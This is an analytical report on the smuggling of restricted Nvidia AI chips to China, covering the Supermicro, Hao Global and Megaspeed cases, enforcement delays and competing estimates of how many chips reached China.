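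Plugging in a dummy server would have revealed that it was fake. A serial number sticker doesn't prove where a server is, because whoever moves the server can leave the sticker behind. Better ways to check a chip's location exist or are in development, but even an ordinary visit would have been harder to fake if the officer had asked to see the machines working.

Inspectors under an international agreement would have to expect the same trick, possibly from a government with far more resources than two brokers. But they would have some advantages over the Commerce Department, which was dealing with a private company in a third country that, according to prosecutors, had already sent the goods away. Most of the hardware the inspectors counted would be in working data centers, and a state that had agreed to inspections could not easily refuse to switch a server on.

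### The pleas and the company's defense

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to begin in November, but in June his lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and that its response could produce documents useful to the defense. The court moved the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive in October.

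Sun pleaded guilty that month to four counts, admitting that he conspired to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among those prosecutors announced in March. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the plea is part of an agreement and that the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027. That date is six months after the start of Liaw's trial, which would suit a prosecution witness, but nobody has disclosed whether Sun agreed to cooperate.

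Reports of a conviction in the Supermicro case therefore refer to Sun. As of December 2026, no court has convicted Liaw or Chang. The most serious charge against them, conspiring to violate the export-control law, carries up to 20 years in prison.

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has called the company a victim. In August its board announced that an independent investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who gave up his posts in March. The company disciplined or dismissed several people in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules. Gerut notes that the company gave few details about the investigators' findings.

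Federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, have demanded documents. Shareholders are also suing. NDTV's *Who Is Cenly Chen, Wife Of Ex-Nvidia Executive Under Scanner* reports that their complaint quotes former employees who say a senior sales executive must have known. No court has tested that claim, and prosecutors have not charged her.

### Hao Global, Lui and the Taiwan case

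The Hao Global case is smaller but further along. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

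Hsu moved the chips through a company, Hao Global, without using a staged warehouse. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, described it as a shell company with virtually no assets. It bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them abroad under false descriptions such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Ganjei called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

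Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. They say Gong's workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN". Yuan allegedly told the people inspecting the goods not to mention China, and discussed a cover story to get detained chips released.

False paperwork is also central to the October 2026 charges against Greg Lui. His servers, worth more than $300 million, allegedly went to China. No court has tested the charges yet.

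Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026 over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Focus Taiwan, the conditions of sale were unusually strict. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and document who would use the servers and for what, and they could not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, the sellers' staff also had to inspect the site.

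Two people from Flying Tiger Technology allegedly got their firm onto the whitelist and planned to resell the servers abroad. The order was for 130 servers, supposedly for a Chief Telecom data center that lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. Prosecutors say the defendants knew this and hid it while having someone ask Nvidia to approve the order. If each server held eight chips and drew about 14 kilowatts, the site would have needed roughly 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. An engineer who knew that figure and visited the site should have seen that it didn't have enough power.

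In most of these cases, the sellers asked for documents and the buyers supplied them, but comparing the size of the order with the customer's means would have revealed more. Hao Global had almost no assets but was buying tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Company-1 allegedly needed forged leases to account for its servers, and Chief Telecom could not have powered the ones in its name. There are similar questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale.

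Insiders or middlemen also helped in every case, from a board member to a warehouse owner. As far as anyone has shown, their motives were commercial. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Supermicro defendants acted to drive sales and revenue. In the Hao Global case, prosecutors declined to speculate about whether foreign governments had taken part or what the chips were for.

Ganjei nevertheless told reporters that this was not about "AI like ChatGPT" but about AI for designing weapons and operating drones. His own office's announcement says the chips have both civilian and military uses, and it mentions large language models first. The chips could have gone to either kind of user, and the plea does not establish which.

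Officials have said little about how they first discovered these schemes. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department was checking on Company-1 by December 2025, but the public account does not include the reason. Hsu was arrested in May 2025, and at some point American officers detained chips that Yuan then allegedly tried to get released. Lui's associate told a Malaysian official by email that 27 servers had gone to China, which suggests that Malaysian officials had been asking questions. Taiwan brought charges a month after investigators there detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company, possibly the same deal. The available record includes no case in which a seller's routine paperwork check exposed the scheme.

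### How far the prosecutions show that enforcement works

When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, praised his colleagues for "swift action in identifying, charging, and stopping" the scheme. The Hao Global case is a better example of such action than the Supermicro case. Ganjei said that officers had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and kept about $100 million more from going overseas. If that sum is part of the $160 million, well over half of the hardware never left the country.

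Prosecutions can also deter people who have not been caught. Liaw, a wealthy co-founder of a public company, now faces a possible prison term. Supermicro's shares fell by more than 20% in premarket trading the day after the charges, which gives other server makers a reason to take compliance seriously. Counting cases cannot measure this deterrence, because people who decide against smuggling leave no record.

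The dates in the Supermicro case are less encouraging. Company-1 began buying in 2024, and the rush of shipments to China came in April and May 2025. The Commerce Department inspected in December, and prosecutors filed charges the following March, about ten months after the rush. If Liaw's trial starts on time, the chips will have been in China for nearly two years by then, long enough to train several models. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department reported two arrests but no recovered servers.

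Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because investigators need to find out who gives the orders and an early arrest can warn everyone else. But when prosecution begins after delivery, it can punish the seller and perhaps discourage the next one, while the buyer keeps the chips. These cases support checking customers before shipment, through licenses or site visits, more than they support longer prison sentences.

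Checks of that kind need staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had between 500 and 600 in recent years. Only some of them work on enforcement, and they cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations help with criminal cases. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025. The servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times that amount.

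Prosecutors also face contradictory signals from the White House, which a larger budget would not fix. In December 2025, Trump approved H200 sales to China hours after the Justice Department announced the Houston charges, which involve the same chip. Lawyers for one of the two remaining defendants argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might show their client's innocence. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not.

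The prosecutors asked the judge to reconsider, and he postponed the trial indefinitely. They argue that nobody had a license for these exports when they took place, whatever Trump decided later. Their argument seems legally sound, and a former supervisor of such cases suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain it to the jury. It may still be hard to persuade jurors that a sale endangered national security when the president has since approved the same chip for the same country.

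## The Megaspeed case: counting the chips in a data center

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. By late 2025 it had imported about 50,000 more AI chips than Nvidia's staff had counted at its sites. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether any of those chips went to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and nobody has proven that it diverted any chips.

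Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed* (2025), 7Road sold it about five months after the first US chip controls to a company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese citizen also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 it passed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who now runs Megaspeed. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

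Megaspeed hasn't explained where the money came from, though customers may have supplied some of it. The Chinese company Alibaba rents Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, which US rules allow, and an Alibaba subsidiary had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian units.

### Imports minus inventory

Nuclear inspectors use a method called material accounting to check that nobody has taken uranium or plutonium for a weapon. They start with the stock at the last count, add what has arrived and subtract what has left on the record. Then they compare the result with what is actually there:

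unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − recorded removals − stock found

Megaspeed started with no chips. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count at least 136,000 arriving by November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Bloomberg also reported, as quoted by Epoch AI, that Nvidia cataloged servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" (graphics processors) at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed had not lawfully sold or returned any chips, about 50,000 would be unaccounted for, or 37% of those that arrived.

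At a nuclear plant, a small difference between recorded and measured material is normal, because some material sticks in the pipes and no instrument is exact. Chips can be counted exactly and servers have serial numbers, so a complete inventory should match the import figure. A gap of 37% means that the inventory was incomplete, the import figure was wrong, or some chips were no longer there.

Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest line. That is more than twice what a two-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all 50,000 of the chips having gone to China.

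Inspectors would also want a separate balance for each model. More than half of the imported chips, at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. If the rest of Nvidia's total of 86,000 were older chips, there would be about 80,000 of those, but the import figures show fewer than 68,000. Nvidia's total may have included Blackwells in storage. If it didn't, the customs records missed some older chips, and more than 60,000 Blackwells were unaccounted for, which is more than the overall gap.

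### Innocent explanations

There are several ways for Megaspeed to own 50,000 chips that Nvidia didn't catalog, and different evidence would settle each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Chips in transit | Freight records with serial numbers, and a second count after delivery |
| Chips in storage | A count of every warehouse on the same day as the data centers |
| Chips at other sites | A full list of leases, checked against power bills and by visits |
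| Lawful resale or return | Contracts and export declarations, confirmed by the new holder |
| Errors in the figures | Serial numbers from sellers' invoices, matched to customs entries |

Chips in transit can explain only a small part of the gap. One batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, but most had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published its report.

Storage is a more plausible explanation, because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to extend licensing requirements to Southeast Asia. A company rushing to beat a deadline could easily buy more servers than it had space to run. Nvidia said it had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the amount in storage matched the amount unaccounted for.

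Some chips may have been at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. The list of data centers Nvidia gave Washington differed from the one Megaspeed gave in public. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centers, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, has ended Megaspeed's contract at a site in Malaysia and given its 68.4 megawatts of power to another customer. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that would run about 55,000 chips, not counting power for cooling, so one overlooked site of this size could account for the whole gap. Megaspeed also had to move any chips it kept there, so earlier counts are out of date.

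The figures could be wrong in either direction. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might appear twice in the customs data. Nvidia's number is a count of servers and racks converted into chips, so a server whose chips had been removed would still count as full unless the inspector opened it or switched it on.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not settle whether Megaspeed is in practice a Chinese company, which US investigators are also examining. If it is, it could be in breach of the controls even if no chip left Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

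### The checks from 2024 to 2026

The first known American check was in September 2024, when an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia. The date comes from Sky News Arabia's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* points out that the machines might have just arrived or might have been about to leave. An inspector could have found out which by recording the serial numbers, sealing the boxes and coming back a month later. Officials suspected that Megaspeed had already sent some chips to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

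In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into several companies that had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that an anonymous tip led to a series of raids that month, apparently as part of the same inquiry. The police were looking for false declarations to the server suppliers, which would be a crime under Singapore's own law, since Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls.

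In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On June 24 American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. No count of chips from the visit has become public. The check seems to have taken place in Singapore, while most of the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The inspectors could therefore test the company's paperwork and its chief executive's answers, but they could hardly have confirmed how many chips there were. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

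Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because some of Megaspeed's staff did not want visiting Nvidia employees to examine their systems. Such resistance is a warning sign, though a cloud provider also has to protect its customers' data. Nvidia was much more reassuring in public, telling Tom's Hardware in December 2025, six months after the ban, that it had found "no evidence of diversion" and that the chips were "where they are supposed to be" (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties*, 2025).

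The ban also failed to stop deliveries. Financial Express' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties ‘Normal’ after spy allegations* cites trade records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate kept buying equipment containing Nvidia chips until February 2026. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through server makers and distributors, so some of these deliveries may have filled older orders or come from other companies.

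On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List and said it would presume against granting licenses to supply them. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a judgment about what the companies might do, not a finding that they did it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

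### Why the inquiry took two years

The case crossed several borders, and each government had only part of the evidence. Singapore had the purchase declarations, but its law minister said in 2025 that it had "no visibility beyond our borders". It asked the United States and Malaysia for help. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that not all the information Singapore had requested from Washington "was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Malaysia, where most of the hardware was, is investigating Megaspeed's local unit, but its trade minister wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

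The governments may disagree about when they began talking. According to Sky News Arabia's summary, American officials passed their concerns to Singapore and Malaysia after the 2024 visit. But Singapore's home ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on the day of the check in June 2025.

In February 2026, Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence against Alice Huang over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

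Building a criminal case on such evidence takes time, but BIS can add a company to the Entity List without one. It already knew about the boxes in Malaysia, a large discrepancy in the imports and a supplier that had stopped selling, yet it waited 17 months after the June 2025 check. Megaspeed had known of the investigators' interest since at least that check, so there was little reason to hold off for fear of alerting it.

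Politics better explains this part of the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, so the delay was not specific to Megaspeed. Swan, Haberman and colleagues report in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that President Trump was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales or complicating trade with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department, Trump backed his commerce secretary, and Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The listing came within weeks of a scandal that put the company on front pages.

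### The allegation about Alice Huang

The scandal began when Swan and colleagues reported in the New York Times that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had found that she was close to Jensen Huang, who is no relation. The officials already suspected her of helping China get around the chip controls. The report cited anonymous officials and people briefed on classified surveillance.

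Beijing rejects the allegation, and no court has tested it. Reuters could not verify it, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. Two of Reuters' sources thought she had probably shared information but was not a trained spy. Singapore's ministry says it never investigated her for espionage.

The relationship matters for export controls because it may have affected Nvidia's supervision of a customer. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after acknowledging an affair with her. He later testified that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, a period that includes the ban on sales to her company. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he did not recall discussing the ban with her. Nobody has shown that he protected Megaspeed, and Nvidia cut the company off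 during the affair, which is some evidence that he didn't. But he had also publicly vouched for Megaspeed, saying Nvidia had counted every one of its processors, without telling his board about the relationship.

If true, the allegation would connect the Chinese state to a large chip buyer, a connection that prosecutors have not made in the Supermicro case. But an intelligence service may want information about Nvidia or Trump's trade policy whether or not anyone is smuggling chips, so the allegation is not evidence of where the 50,000 chips went.

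### The Senate hearing and Nvidia's review

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump intervened. The board's independent investigation into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him is still under way. The board has also formed a committee on national security and export controls, and the company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Huang confirmed that the chief security officer will now report directly to him. This change may give security more weight, but it won't reassure anyone who doubts Huang himself.

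Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China but said Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them. His answers about Megaspeed were hard to reconcile. CBS News reports that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, yet acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them in 2025.

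Two days earlier, Huang had spoken to two House committees behind closed doors, followed by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs one of the committees, said afterwards that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The senators said they would continue, and their chairman told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The hearing did not produce an agreed count of Megaspeed's chips.

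### A serial number in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found better evidence in a Chinese bank's loan filings. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered an Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. The rack was at a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it. Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer. It then traced the serial numbers to its late 2025 shipments to a customer in Malaysia, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, which cites Reuters.

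The site has other links to Megaspeed. Megaspeed used pictures of it in a 2024 investor presentation without saying it was in China, and Shanghai Shuoyao says it has provided services to Megaspeed. But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the chips. The customer in Malaysia may not have been Megaspeed. One rack would also account for only about a seven-hundredth of the gap.

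An investigator with Gigabyte's invoices could settle the matter for this rack in an afternoon by looking up who bought it and asking the buyer where it went. Doing the same for every server Megaspeed bought would show which ones it still had. The investigator would need records from all the server makers. They would also need each machine's electronic record as well as its sticker, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved stickers to dummy servers. Remote checks of a chip's location might eventually do some of this work.

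### What a seller's inventory can replace

Nvidia has some advantages over a government inspector. It knows its own products and can make access a condition of sale. It also acted quickly when it wanted to, cutting Megaspeed off 17 months before the US government did. Its count of 86,000 chips is the most detailed public figure for what Megaspeed had.

Nvidia's count wasn't independent, because Megaspeed was one of its best customers. Nvidia also can't search a warehouse if the owner refuses, or demand another company's invoices, bank records and power bills. And it decides how much to publish. In December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If that meant 95%, 6,800 chips would still be missing, enough to fill 850 eight-chip servers.

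The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its processors. The inventory could be useful, particularly if it includes serial numbers, but Megaspeed is paying for it while under investigation.

In nuclear safeguards, a plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors from an international agency check them against their own measurements and other records. Inspectors could check AI chips in the same way, starting from a seller's or owner's inventory. In the Megaspeed case, most of the necessary information existed, but it was spread among Nvidia, the server makers and the authorities of several countries, and nobody was required to combine it.

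Singapore has offered to help with part of this. Wong says the government knows exactly how advanced chips are deployed in data centers in Singapore and can help the United States check them. It is also working on an arrangement that would let the United States do its own enforcement there. These measures would cover few of the chips in question, because Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but only about 1% of the chips were used there, and Megaspeed's went to Malaysia and Indonesia.

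## How many chips reached China: Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of China's computing capacity at the low end of that range and the main source at the high end. Much of the uncertainty is about the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found.

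Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, covers chips physically brought into China but not those that Chinese customers rent abroad. The institute built two models, one starting from chips that have left legitimate supply chains and the other from chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two models ought to give about the same total. Several inputs are unknown, so Epoch AI ran each model as a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing those inputs at random from plausible ranges many times and reporting the spread of the results.

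### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion model starts from a dozen alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s, and the largest is the Supermicro case, with about 80,000 chips. The total is higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), at about 282,000, because many of the chips are newer models. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the H100e total.

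Neither case is proven, so Epoch AI discounts both. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases went to China, because most of them did according to the indictment. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the missing chips did. It then applies a further discount by treating reports of smuggling as about 80% accurate.

The model then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that about 25% of smuggling has been detected. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. One reason to expect a fairly high rate is that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments.

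A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that guess. The middle column below is the full 282,000 H100e divided by different detection rates. The right-hand column uses the same rates but starts from about 153,000 H100e, which is 80% of the sum of three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after discounts (H100e) |
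|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The totals in the top row are eight times those in the bottom row, though both are based on the same evidence. Epoch AI says the available evidence isn't enough to choose confidently between a rate of 10% and one of 80%.

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is less than half of the 1.1 million that the full list of allegations gives at a 25% detection rate. The discounts explain most of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from how the simulation combines its ranges.

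The report gives inconsistent 90% ranges for the detection rate: 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost identical, at 25% and 24.5%, so the central estimate would hardly change, but the low end would rise because an upper limit of 60% instead of 80% raises the discounted total in the table by a third.

Applying a single detection rate is also crude when two cases dominate the list. At 25%, about 460,000 H100e of the discounted total would be undiscovered smuggling, more than three times the size of the whole alleged Supermicro operation. Large schemes leave many traces, which is a reason to think investigators have found a larger share of them than of small ones. But they can also stay hidden for a long time. Before the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations became public, the same method would have started from at most about 30,000 H100e.

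The Megaspeed case alone could change the estimate substantially. If all the missing chips turned up in Malaysia, the discounted total at a 25% rate would fall by about 180,000 H100e. Proof that they had all gone to China would raise it by the same amount.

### Counting the resellers

The second model multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times reported nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

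For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 resellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are roughly 75 resellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI estimates that resellers handle 82% of the trade. Dividing 120,000 by 82% gives a total of just under 150,000 chips for the year.

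The figures for 2025 are less certain because journalists published fewer counts of resellers, so Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger sales between April and July, when the US restriction on the H20 pushed buyers toward the black market. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes the main source for that period, a Financial Times investigation based on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

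This model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Many of its inputs are sellers' own claims, which makes the estimate less reliable. A shop may advertise chips it doesn't have, two shops may offer the same stock, and resellers may sell to one another, so one chip may be counted twice.

Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale model's 700,000. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so a very high draw from one model raises the average more than a low draw can lower it.

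Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. The combined low end, 290,000, is above the low end of either model alone. This narrowing is justified if the two models' errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Five cases appear in both datasets, and some of the servers that the Financial Times traced may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The separate models' wider ranges probably reflect the uncertainty better.

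### Two other estimates and their shared inputs

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist modeled small purchases by shell companies and larger ones by cloud providers set up as fronts. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

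*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a new simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100e.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
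| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Some of the differences come from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older and weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more B200s than ChinaTalk did, and a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The estimates are closer in number of chips, at about 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

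The three estimates are far from independent, so their agreement mostly shows that similar assumptions about the same evidence lead to similar answers. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and several of its numbers. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024, and the two later ones also use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. When the Supermicro news broke, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, commented on Epoch AI's work before it came out.

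ChinaTalk's one check of a different kind was a colleague's separate estimate of the computing capacity China would need to train and run its models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e, including rented capacity. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of that total, so if ChinaTalk's smuggling figure were wrong by half, the total would change by just 8%, too little for this check to detect.

Customs records are a better test. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has to hide the destination when the servers leave Malaysia, but has less reason to hide their origin when they reach China, where selling them is legal. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro figures, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e.

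Such gaps can also have innocent causes. For example, when servers built in Malaysia reach China through Hong Kong, China may record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia records them as exports to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, so the two figures can't be added together. But the gap comes from official statistics, and it is large enough to make the smallest estimates of smuggling look doubtful.

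Documented counts of individual chips are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

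### Figures for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the end of 2025 and includes no forecast of whether smuggling would grow. Export rules had loosened again, at least formally, and investigators had broken up several smuggling networks. Both changes could reduce smuggling.

The figures for 2026 are rougher. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports an estimate of 276,000 chips for the year from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which assumed that smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce. The article also cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months. This doesn't show whether smuggling rose or fell, because smugglers could have been delivering less or buyers could have wanted more.

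In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China over the years. The firm said the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, assuming the figure covers only the chips' own rated power.

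If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers, the number of chips would be about half as large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The total would then be about 1.1 million H200s or 750,000 B200s, which is between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100e. The lower figure would fit within Epoch AI's range even before adding anything for 2026. SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to check because it has not published a number of chips or a breakdown by model.

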